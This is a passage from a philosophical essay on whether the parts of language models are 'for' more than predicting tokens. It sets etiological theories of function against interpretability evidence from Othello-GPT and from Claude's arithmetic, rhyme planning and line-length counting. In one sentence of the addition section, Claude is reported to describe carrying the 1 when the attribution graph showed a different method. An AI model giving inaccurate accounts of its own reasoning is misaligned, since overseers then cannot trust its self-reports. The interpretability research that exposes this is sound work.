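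Garson and Papineau also appeal to addiction. Normally, an unexpected reward releases dopamine in the brain, which strengthens the connections that led to the reward. Cocaine causes a large release of dopamine without any biological benefit. The learning system evolved to strengthen behaviour that brings real benefits, so the connections behind drug-seeking can't inherit a function from it. They nonetheless find it natural to say that those connections are for getting the drug. If so, learning must create functions by itself. This is their weakest argument, because it is at least as natural to call the connections a malfunction.

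A comparison between two ways of training is more persuasive. Suppose that gradient descent and the procedure with a hundred copies arrive at the same weights for the same task. If functions require copying and selection, the weights from the second method have functions, but the same weights from gradient descent may have none. This difference seems irrelevant to understanding the two networks.

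Roloff, who defends Millikan, thinks that functions based on persistence explain less than functions based on reproduction and are at best a marginal case. In one respect, though, training explains more than natural selection does. Cummins objects that selection can't explain why an individual has a part, but training does explain why a particular network has a certain circuit.

Nicholas Shea's account of functions in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is less demanding than Garson's. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) groups Shea with philosophers who think that functions can come from a historical process of stabilisation, such as learning from feedback. Such a process does not require competition between rivals. Pre-training easily fits this description, because the loss depends on the network's outputs and gradient descent changes the weights until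 the good outputs are stable.

An account like this needs a criterion for which kinds of stabilisation confer functions. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever something disturbs it, but the ball's position has no function. Learning from feedback plausibly does confer functions, since, unlike with Hebb's rule, a connection's effects determine whether it gets stronger. A philosopher who accepts Shea's approach has little reason to deny that training confers functions, though one who accepts Millikan's has plenty.

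### What would lowering the loss make a part for?

Goldstein and Levinstein propose that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss during training. In their view, optimisation provides "a clear sense of a goal" and a difference between pursuing it normally and abnormally. The ball in the bowl is a problem for this view too, since it minimises its height just as training minimises the loss. The proposal needs a further condition, such as competition or the right kind of feedback, before the comparison with natural selection supports it.

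We also learn very little about a part from the fact that it helped to lower the loss. Both weights in the rain network did, so both get the same description, although one responds to clouds and the other to umbrellas. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, however, that training can select for more specific abilities. A model that has to predict the words of a physics textbook would benefit from tracking some physics, so training on prediction could select for tracking features of the world.

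Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reaches a more modest conclusion about a simpler system. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model uses for a word. The talk abstract on Umeå University's website starts from Word2Vec, a 2013 method by Tomáš Mikolov that learns embeddings from how words occur near each other, without attention heads or fine-tuning. Mallory uses a version of Millikan's theory in which a state's content depends on the mechanisms that use it. On this version, the rat's surviving connection represents something edible rather than something red, because the rat's eating succeeds only if there is food.

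Mallory uses this method to conclude that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. The embedding for "cat" would be about the contexts in which that word is used, not about cats. Mallory also concludes that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for ones that both describe how things are and direct what happens next.

This account should appeal to people who call language models autocomplete, although it gives the parts more specific functions than lowering the loss. But Word2Vec is about the most favourable case for them, because its embeddings feed directly into predictions about nearby words. In a network with dozens of layers, most parts feed into other parts, which may require input quite different from what would directly help predict a word.

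### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Grzankowski and colleagues offer a more mathematical reason to compare training with evolution. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a learner picks responses at random, in proportion to their "learning weights", and adds to the weight of any response that succeeds. Suppose responses A and B both start with a weight of 1. If the learner tries A and earns a reward of 1, A's weight rises to 2, and the chance of picking A next time rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if a population has one individual of type A and one of type B, and the A has one offspring while the B has none, type A's share of the population rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The learning weights behave like the proportions of types in a population, and the reward like fitness.

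The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't describe pre-training, which Grzankowski and colleagues treat as reinforcement learning. After "So long and thanks for", a reinforcement learner might try "the", get no reward, and learn nothing about "all". In pre-training, the text supplies the answer, without the network trying anything. If the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, as in the textbook's example, one step raises the score for "all" in proportion to the missing 0.56 and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. This is closer to a teacher correcting an exercise than to animals competing for food.

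The comparison with natural selection suits the later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and its attempts are scored. Even then, training makes a kind of response more common, not a kind of circuit. To attribute a function to a circuit, researchers would still have to show that it helped produce the successful responses, as a heart helps an animal survive.

### Functions from people's intentions

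Language models are artefacts, and most artefacts get their functions from people. Millikan's second way for a thing to get a function is to be produced by something that already has one. Since natural selection didn't build gradient descent, a function acquired this way would also have to depend on the developers' intentions.

Developers don't design a network's parts, which makes it difficult to derive the parts' functions from the developers' intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* cites Hurshman (2024), who argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions of this kind because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. In reply, the paper gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but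 they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea. The minerals help it do so by forming plates, so forming plates is arguably what the minerals are for.

The same abstract defines a system's "deployment function" as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function. This resembles Cummins's account, except that people's purposes determine which capacity of the system matters, so a component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning. The abstract also argues that researchers who study the insides of models mostly want to explain how well the models do the tasks people now use them for, whatever their training rewarded.

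On this view, if people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is what it is for, even if developers trained it only to predict tokens. Functions therefore change with the user. If one company uses a model to write advertising jingles and another uses an identical copy to check tax forms, a circuit that finds rhymes has a function in the first copy and probably none in the second. Garson would object because he wants functions to be facts about the world that don't depend on anyone's interests, but such dependence seems acceptable for a corkscrew or a chatbot.

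Developers' intentions are a poor basis for the claim that a model's parts are only for predicting tokens. Few developers want the predictions for their own sake. They pre-train a model on prediction because it is a good way to get a system that can do other things.

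## If every part was kept because it improved prediction, is prediction all that it is for?

Even if training gives the parts of a network their functions, and gradient descent kept every part because it lowered the loss, the parts could be for more than predicting tokens. People who call language models autocomplete would conclude otherwise, but by their reasoning the heart, the liver and the eye would only be for reproduction, since natural selection kept them because they helped animals leave offspring.

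### A chain of effects

A heart helps an animal reproduce only indirectly. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, describe its effects as a chain, in which the heart produces each effect by producing the one before it. The part of the adding network that carries the one has a similar chain of effects. In "27 + 35 =", the units add up to 12, so the network has to add an extra one to the tens to get 62 instead of 52.

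| Heart | Part that carries the one |
|---|---|
| contracts | sends a signal when the units come to ten or more |
| so moves blood | so raises the tens by one |
| so delivers oxygen | so leads the network to the right sum |
| so keeps the animal alive | so raises the probability of the right token |
| so helps it reproduce | so lowers the loss |

Natural selection favoured hearts because of the whole chain of effects, since hearts that contracted without moving blood wouldn't have helped anything survive. Gradient descent likewise kept the carrying part because of everything in the second column. A signal that never reached the tens would not have changed the loss.

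Every organ that selection favoured ultimately helps an animal reproduce, so a biologist who knew only this about the heart, liver and lungs couldn't say how they differ. Fagerberg and Garson argue that the parts of an organism are supposed to do different things, and that if shared effects counted as functions, all the parts would have the same one. Similarly, every part of a network that training kept ultimately helps lower the loss, so this effect can't distinguish a part that carries the one in addition from a part that recognises French.

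They call the mistake a fallacy of division, which means attributing a property of a whole to one of its parts. For example, a choir can sing a four-part chord that no single singer can. The heart can pump more or less on its own, but moving blood around the body also requires arteries, veins and enough blood, so they consider circulation the function of the whole circulatory system. Similarly, the carrying part can't predict "62" on its own, because other parts have to read the digits, add the tens and turn the result into a token. Even if the whole network is for predicting tokens, it doesn't follow that this part is.

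The parts of a complex system usually don't share the function of the whole, because the system works by having its parts do different jobs. Some other properties do pass from wholes to parts. For example, every piece of a solid copper statue is copper.

### Which link is the function?

In 1995 Karen Neander proposed a rule for choosing a link in the chain. Fagerberg and Garson report that she accepted that every effect in the chain could count as a function, but held that a part malfunctions only if it can't perform its most specific function, the first in the chain. Her example is a mammal that can't conceive because its fallopian tubes are blocked. The tubes are malfunctioning, but no biologist would say that the ovaries are, even though they aren't helping the animal to conceive.

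Engineers need the same distinction. If a car won't start because the timing is off, every part of the engine is failing to make the car go, but replacing the crankshaft won't fix it. Likewise, if the part of the adding network that adds the tens breaks, the network will get 27 + 35 wrong even if the carrying part works.

Misprints show more clearly how carrying differs from lowering the loss. Suppose a training text reads "27 + 35 = 52", and the network computes 62 and so gives "52" a probability of 0.01. The loss at that position is 4.6, and the part that carries the 1 helped make it that high. If the part's only function were to lower the loss, it would have failed here, even though it carried the 1 correctly.

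The carrying part also has what Neander called a response function, the function of doing something only when a certain condition holds. For example, a toaster should heat up when someone plugs it in and presses the lever, and one that heats up in a box in the attic is faulty. The carrying part can therefore go wrong by sending no signal on 27 + 35, which gives 52 instead of 62, or by sending one on 21 + 35, which gives 66 instead of 56.

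Fagerberg and Garson go further than Neander and say that only the first link is a function, while the rest are useful consequences. They acknowledge that nearly everyone else who writes on the problem disagrees. The usual view is that a cardiologist can say the heart's function is pumping and a lung specialist can say it is delivering oxygen, without either being wrong. The stricter view works well for hearts but less well for zebra stripes. The most specific thing stripes do is presumably to reflect light in bands, yet most biologists would say they are for deterring flies. Fagerberg and Garson treat such statements as shorthand, which seems a little strained.

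The autocomplete argument fails on both views. If every link counts, the carrying part has at least two functions, carrying and improving prediction, so prediction isn't all that it is for. If only the first link counts, improving prediction isn't its function at all. A defender of the argument would have to say that only the last link counts, and then explain why the heart isn't only for reproduction.

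One possible explanation is that developers write the training objective down as a formula, while evolution has no formula. Having a formula makes the last link easier to state, but it gives no reason to ignore the other links.

Someone could also describe the carrying part at a lower level and say that it merely multiplies numbers. Fagerberg and Garson answer the equivalent claim about hearts. A heart pumps because its valves and chambers do various things, but those activities belong to the components and have their own place in the hierarchy. Similarly, the individual units that make up the carrying part do the multiplying.

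The chain of effects doesn't prove that a network contains parts like the one that carries in addition. In the network that stores all 10,000 sums separately, the most specific effect of a stored answer is to raise the probability of one token after one sum, so "predicting a token" is a fair description of its function. The autocomplete view could therefore be true of a network made entirely of such parts, but the training objective wouldn't make it true.

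### Levels of optimisation

Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten by separating levels of optimisation. The outermost level for humans is evolution, which shaped the genome. A genome is too small to hold everything an animal needs to know, and it can't contain a person's native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced ways of learning from experience. Alexander considers predictive coding the most powerful of these. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better.

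For language models, the outermost level is the companies that design them for profit, and the next is training on next-token prediction. Below these, in both brains and networks, are the structures that learning produced, such as a method for doing arithmetic. Alexander thinks people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing the process that built these structures with what the structures do.

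Alexander's essay cites an older one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, which claims that organisms follow routines that helped their ancestors reproduce and don't calculate which action would leave the most descendants. Alexander gives the example of a monk who swears an oath of celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Similarly, a part of a network that carries digits in addition could keep doing so when the network reads the homework of a child who always forgets to carry, even though this makes the network's predictions worse.

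Alexander admits that comparing next-token prediction with evolution is "slightly off", because evolution corresponds to the AI companies. The better comparison is with the brain's prediction of its senses. In this version, children learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". This compares processes at the same level, but it is less persuasive to anyone who doubts predictive coding, whereas nobody in this debate doubts evolution.

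The comparison with evolution also makes the autocomplete view look weaker than it is. People aren't reproducing when they work on a maths problem, but a network working on one is producing probabilities for the next token, as it does every time it runs. A heart valve is a fairer comparison, because the circulatory system moves blood with every beat, just as a network makes a prediction with every run. Yet the valve's own job is to stop blood flowing backwards.

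Alexander also relies on what people are thinking about when they do maths, which is poor evidence about what the parts of their brains are for. People rarely think about their blood pressure, but some of their brain cells regulate it. If predictive coding is right, a great many brain cells have the function of predicting other cells' signals, even in someone thinking only about algebra. So a defender of the autocomplete view could accept everything Alexander says about thoughts and still maintain that the parts of a network only predict. Evidence about the parts themselves would answer that defender better, and Alexander offers some, from an experiment on how Claude tracks the length of a line.

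### The frog and the fly

A more serious objection to the chain of effects is that it assumes we can say what each link is. That may be easy for the carrying part, but suppose a network has a part that connects "Poland" with "Warsaw". The part might keep track of which city is the capital of which country, or of which words tend to follow which. In ordinary text these nearly always agree, so a history of training on that text may not settle which the part is for.

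The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem for animals. A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose for simplicity that in its natural surroundings, the small dark moving things are exactly the flies. Then snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things did. Fodor concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's detector is for flies or for small dark moving things. The difference matters because a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the detector is for flies, but not if it is for small dark moving things.

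The usual answer relies on a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in 1984. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, restates it:

- There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it.
- There is selection *for* a trait if having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better.

Sober illustrates this with a sorting toy. In Fodor's retelling, the toy contains round and square marbles and a filter with round holes. If all the round marbles are red and none of the square ones are, only red marbles get through. There is selection of red marbles but selection for roundness, because the marbles get through by being round, and a round green marble would have passed too.

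Fodor conceded that there is a fact about what the toy selects for, and attributed this to how the mechanism works. Sober replies that nature contains mechanisms too. Biologists have good evidence, for instance, that insecticides selected for resistance in pests, and if Fodor's argument were sound, no such claim could be true. Sober seems to be right, since two traits can be perfectly correlated even when only one of them makes a difference.

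Sober's distinction explains why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping, but it doesn't settle the case of the frog, where neither candidate function is a mere side effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, detecting small dark moving things and getting food both helped the frog's ancestors survive, since they got food by detecting those things.

Philosophers have given at least four accounts of what the frog's visual state represents. Millikan says it represents food, because the system that uses it to catch prey succeeded only when there was food where the frog snapped. Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Nicholas Agar combines the two and says it represents small, dark, moving food. David Papineau thinks there may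 be no definite answer for a creature as simple as a frog.

For a network that has only had pre-training, Millikan's and Neander's approaches both seem to favour the view that its parts are about words rather than the world. The part that connects "Poland" with "Warsaw" receives only the results of processing text, so Neander's point about sensitivity applies. The parts that use its output succeed when "Warsaw" is the next token, whether or not Warsaw is the capital. Mallory's conclusion about word embeddings would then hold for this part of a much larger network too.

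### Two inputs with identical gradients

Training can also produce a tie that Sober's distinction doesn't break. Take the rain network again, with $w_1$ for "clouds" and $w_2$ for "umbrella". Let $x_1$ be 1 if the text contains "clouds" and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for "umbrella". When the next token is "rain", the slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (p-1)\,x_1 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (p-1)\,x_2$$

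When the next token is "sun", $p$ replaces $p-1$ in both slopes. Suppose that every training text containing one of the words also contains the other. Then $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so the slopes are always equal and gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. The difference between the weights therefore stays the same as it was before training.

Suppose that three such networks start with different weights and train on the same texts until the weights add up to 2:

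| Weights at the start | Weights after training | Probability of "rain" after both words | Probability of "rain" after "clouds" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The three networks have the same loss at every step of training, but they end up relying on different words. One uses only "clouds", another uses only "umbrella", and the third uses both. These differences come entirely from the starting weights, which programmers normally set at random.

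An etiological theorist can still say that $w_1$ is for responding to "clouds", because nothing else affects it. But a later part that receives only the total score might be for responding to clouds, to umbrellas or to wet weather in general, and no step of training favoured one of these over the others. Its causal role is much easier to establish, because an experimenter only has to give the network a text that mentions clouds and no umbrella.

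It is unclear how often this happens in practice. A training set of trillions of tokens will contain exceptions to most correlations, and each exception can help gradient descent distinguish the two properties. But very rare exceptions may have little effect. Weight decay would also change the result here by steadily shrinking the gap and moving all three networks towards relying on both words equally.

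Ties like this make it hard to determine a part's exact function from its history. But all the candidates (clouds, umbrellas, wet weather) are more specific than predicting tokens, so the ties don't support the autocomplete view.

### Probable answers and true answers

Training text contains errors, jokes and fiction, so familiar wording is sometimes false. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that in such cases pre-training favours the familiar wording over the facts.

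Williams imagines that the capital of Poland officially moves from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear the news at first, so most still finish the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model trained before the change also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but still right if its task is to give the most likely continuation, because what people write has hardly changed.

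The example shows that the two tasks have different standards, but it doesn't show which task the model has. To decide that, Williams uses Shea's account, on which the outcomes that stabilised a system's behaviour determine its task. Frogs kept snapping at small dark moving things because those things were food, so catching food is the frog's task. In pre-training, the loss depends only on which token came next. If the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, training does nothing to discourage it. Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises a tendency to produce probable continuations, and that truth matters only to the extent that true continuations are also probable.

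Williams seems to be right that a purely pre-trained network, taken as a whole, has the task of producing probable text. An obvious objection is that people write "Warsaw" *because* Warsaw is the capital. That fact explains the text, which explains the weights, so perhaps the fact stabilised the network's behaviour, as food stabilised the frog's. But snapping at small dark things would no longer help frogs survive if those things were all lead pellets, whereas gradient descent would reward "Kraków" if every training text had "Kraków", regardless of where Poland's government sat.

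Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) supports this with a different example. A network trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing would probably become good at predicting that language. So training on prediction doesn't seem to give a system a function involving the world, though Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training can.

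Grindrod's example is a good argument against the claim that prediction *always* produces such functions, but a weaker one about networks that train on English. The artificial language contains no facts about the world for a network to use, whereas English text is full of them. Animals that evolved in total darkness would have no eyes for seeing, but that wouldn't be evidence about whether our eyes are for seeing.

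### Could the parts track the world anyway?

Williams holds that the task of a whole pre-trained network doesn't settle whether its parts deal only with words. The network might use facts to produce probable text. If a prompt suggests that the writer is bad at geography, the network might first find a country's real capital and then give a wrong one instead, because that writer is more likely to get it wrong. Finding the real capital would then be one part's job, even though the whole network's task is only to match the text. Or the network might link "Poland" to "Warsaw" purely because the words occur together.

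Finding a pattern inside the network that matches the world doesn't settle the question either. Researchers have found that models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and that activations for places and events partly match geography and dates. But such matches are easy to find. In one of Williams's examples, distances in a frog's brain activity might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance, and this would explain nothing about the frog. A match with real colours could also be a side effect of a match with how people use colour words.

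*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise emphasises what a state does within the larger system, not just what it varies with. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that such matches exist but also objects that models acquire them by predicting text, not by acting or taking part in society. That may matter for what words mean. As an argument about what a part is for, it has the same weakness as the autocomplete argument, because how a network acquired a part doesn't determine which link in the chain the part contributes.

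Williams counts a match as a representation only if the network uses it. Later processing has to depend on the internal pattern, and the network's success has to depend on how well that pattern matches what it is supposed to represent. There is some evidence that later processing does depend on internal patterns. In one experiment, adding the same list of numbers to a model's activations pushed it from country names towards their capitals, though this had no effect in 37% of cases.

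Williams proposes changing a network's activations to match real capitals more closely, and separately changing them to match the words that most often occur together, to see which the network's success depends on. This works only if the two differ somewhere, and they probably do. "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". If the first change improves the network's performance more than the second, the network is probably using the real capitals.

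Performance here has to mean giving high probability to likely text, not giving true answers, because the pre-trained network's task is to predict text.

Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023. They took two pre-trained models and moved their activations for a city towards or away from the values for its real latitude and longitude. Moving them away made the models considerably worse at identifying which country the city was in, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers for truth instead of probability, and didn't compare the effect with what happens when common word pairings are disrupted. The result is suggestive, but a network that relied on word pairings might also have done worse if the change happened to disturb them.

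Even a perfect version of the test would mainly show what a part contributes now. To conclude that tracking capitals is the part's etiological function, researchers would also need evidence that training kept the part because it tracked capitals. This is reasonable to expect if the part has improved predictions in this way since early in training, but the rain network illustrates that a part's present behaviour can depend a lot on chance.

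Suppose a pre-trained network completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", in a passage where a careless writer probably would. People who call the network autocomplete are right that it hasn't malfunctioned, since it was supposed to match the text and did. But one part of it may have correctly produced "Canberra" while another detected signs of a careless writer and suppressed that answer, or it may have had only an association between "Australia" and "Sydney".

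## What do experiments show the parts of a language model doing?

Researchers can record and change a network's internal activity to test whether it worked out "Canberra" before writing "Sydney", which its output alone can't show. On Cummins's account, this is the right kind of evidence about a part's function because it concerns what the part contributes now. An experimenter has to find out what the part responds to, and then whether the rest of the network depends on that part.

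### Probes

Researchers can test whether a model's activations contain information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They run thousands of sentences through the model and save the activations at one layer. They label each sentence "singular" or "plural" and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to guess the label from the activations alone. If the probe also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

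A model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be decoded from its internal activity. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With a good enough instrument, an observer could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does nothing with the word.

A probe with layers of its own may also compute the answer itself from cruder information, as a person could work out the score of a football match from a list of the goals. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only add up the activations with fixed weights.

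### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers have to interfere with the model. The simplest way to ablate a part is to set its activity to zero. But Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero in normal use. Zeroing a part may therefore put the network in a state it never otherwise enters, and performance may drop for that reason alone. Replacing the activity with its average over many texts does less damage but can cause the same problem.

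Activation patching replaces a part's activity with activity from a different text. Millière and Buckner describe it in three runs:

1. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and save all the activations.
2. They run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin".
3. They run the German prompt again, but give one part the activity it had in the French run.

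If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the part carried information that later parts used in choosing the capital. Researchers repeat this for many parts to find the ones that matter.

Ablating a part of a model can show that a task requires it, but not that the parts found so far are enough to do the task. To test whether they are enough, researchers replace the activity of everything outside those parts, which together form a proposed circuit, and check whether the model can still do the task. According to Hanna and colleagues, the circuits that pass usually make up no more than 5% of a model.

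### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses this information to perform a task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

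A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. To test the second, researchers reduce the information about the property, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to 99% "was", the intervention has probably damaged something else.

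To test the third criterion, researchers correct the information and see whether the output improves. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to indicate a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

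Real experiments only approximate these tests. The same activations usually carry information about many properties, and nobody can check that all the others stay the same when one is changed. Harding accepts that evidence for a representation will therefore be a matter of degree.

### A board inside an Othello network

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board, and a single move can change several of those colours.

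In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token standing for a square, and the network was given neither the board nor the rules. In new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The network hadn't just memorised games, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games.

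A probe with a hidden layer could read the state of each board square from the trained network with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. The probe with the hidden layer may therefore have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

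Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The best probe was right 99.6% of the time.

Some of that accuracy is possible without working out which discs have flipped, because anyone who knew where each player had placed discs could guess many of the colours. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore uses the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped as its baseline. In a new test of the original network, a linear probe recovered 92% of the information that the flips add, so the network does seem to track them.

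Nanda and colleagues then tested for use by editing the board. Let $x$ be the network's activations at some layer and $d$ the direction that the probe associates with "mine" for a certain square. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of this direction at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The researchers compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.10 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Without the edit, its moves averaged 2.72 errors when judged against the same edited boards. Making an occupied square appear empty worked better, with an average of 0.02 errors.

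The feature for a square supplies the state of that square, which later parts of the network combine with the states of others. It doesn't favour any particular token. For example, an opponent's disc on E6 can help make E7 a legal move if the player has a disc on E5, but not if E5 is empty.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its internal board and then using it to find legal moves. This slightly oversimplifies the end of a game, because from about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a shortcut when few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves as expected, with 0.112 errors, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

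Findings from a network trained on one board game may not apply to other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board. But Othello has simple rules and a small vocabulary. Some networks also predict well without the internal model that researchers expected.

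### Addition in Claude

A single unit in a large language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the units hard to interpret one by one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for many of the units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The substitute is built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret.

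For a given prompt, the researchers record which features are active and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others. They remove the features that hardly affect the answer and group those with related meanings. The resulting diagram of the steps from prompt to answer is called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers test it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude.

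Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The Texas features evidently supplied the state for finding the capital, although "Texas" wasn't the next token.

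The graph for "36+59=" shows two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, and in it a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

Claude therefore has a stored table, like one of the two imaginary adding networks, but the table covers single digits instead of whole sums. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, but the graph for that conversation showed the same two calculations as before.

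The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of scientific references, in which the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and would end at minute 45.

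Claude's processing of the program fragment "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" is even harder to describe as a series of guesses at the next token. The features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards outputting "9", which would be wrong. But other features respond to the multiplication still to come, and the addition features help by supplying the 9 as an input to the next step, which gives 27.

Some features do fit the autocomplete description. The Dallas graph ends with a group of features that raises the probability of "Austin", and the addition graph includes features that favour numbers ending in 5. These features come near the end of the calculation, as one would expect, since the network has to finish by producing a token.

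### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line-break token, before Claude had written any of that line.

The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and activated one for "green". This changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and 70% of the lines ended with the chosen word. Claude usually changed the whole line to fit that word. For instance, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

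The "rabbit" features raise the probability of "rabbit" several tokens early, as a defender of the autocomplete view can say, but they also influence the words that come before it. In the original couplet, they promoted the word "like", which begins a comparison that "rabbit" completes. When the researchers suppressed the features, Claude chose a different lead-in that suited "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always choose the rhyme early, or their method may have missed the features for some words.

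### Counting characters to end a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. This is harder for a model than for a person, because the model receives tokens as code numbers that don't indicate word length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

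In the paper's main example, the lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, which leaves room for eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so Claude starts a new line. To do so, it estimates the current line's length, compares this with the width of the earlier lines, and compares the remaining room with the length of the next word.

A linear probe on Claude's activations predicted the number of characters in the line almost perfectly. Claude represents the count as a position on a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. Ten features divide up the curve, each responding to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. If Claude stored the count as a single quantity that grew with each character, 150 different counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very large activations.

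Certain attention heads compare the number of characters so far in a line with the line width, and respond most strongly when the number is slightly below the width. One such head produces nearly the same output with five characters left as with 17, but several heads tuned to different distances can together distinguish the two cases. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the expected next word, and raise or lower the probability of a line break.

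When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional count, Claude became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. Replacing the count with the average activity for other counts changed whether Claude started a new line before "aluminum". These experiments satisfy Harding's second criterion about as well as any on a large model.

The counting features represent the current length of the line, and other parts of the model determine whether that length makes a line break likely. At 42 characters, a break is likely if the limit is 50 and the next word is long, but unlikely if the limit is 80.

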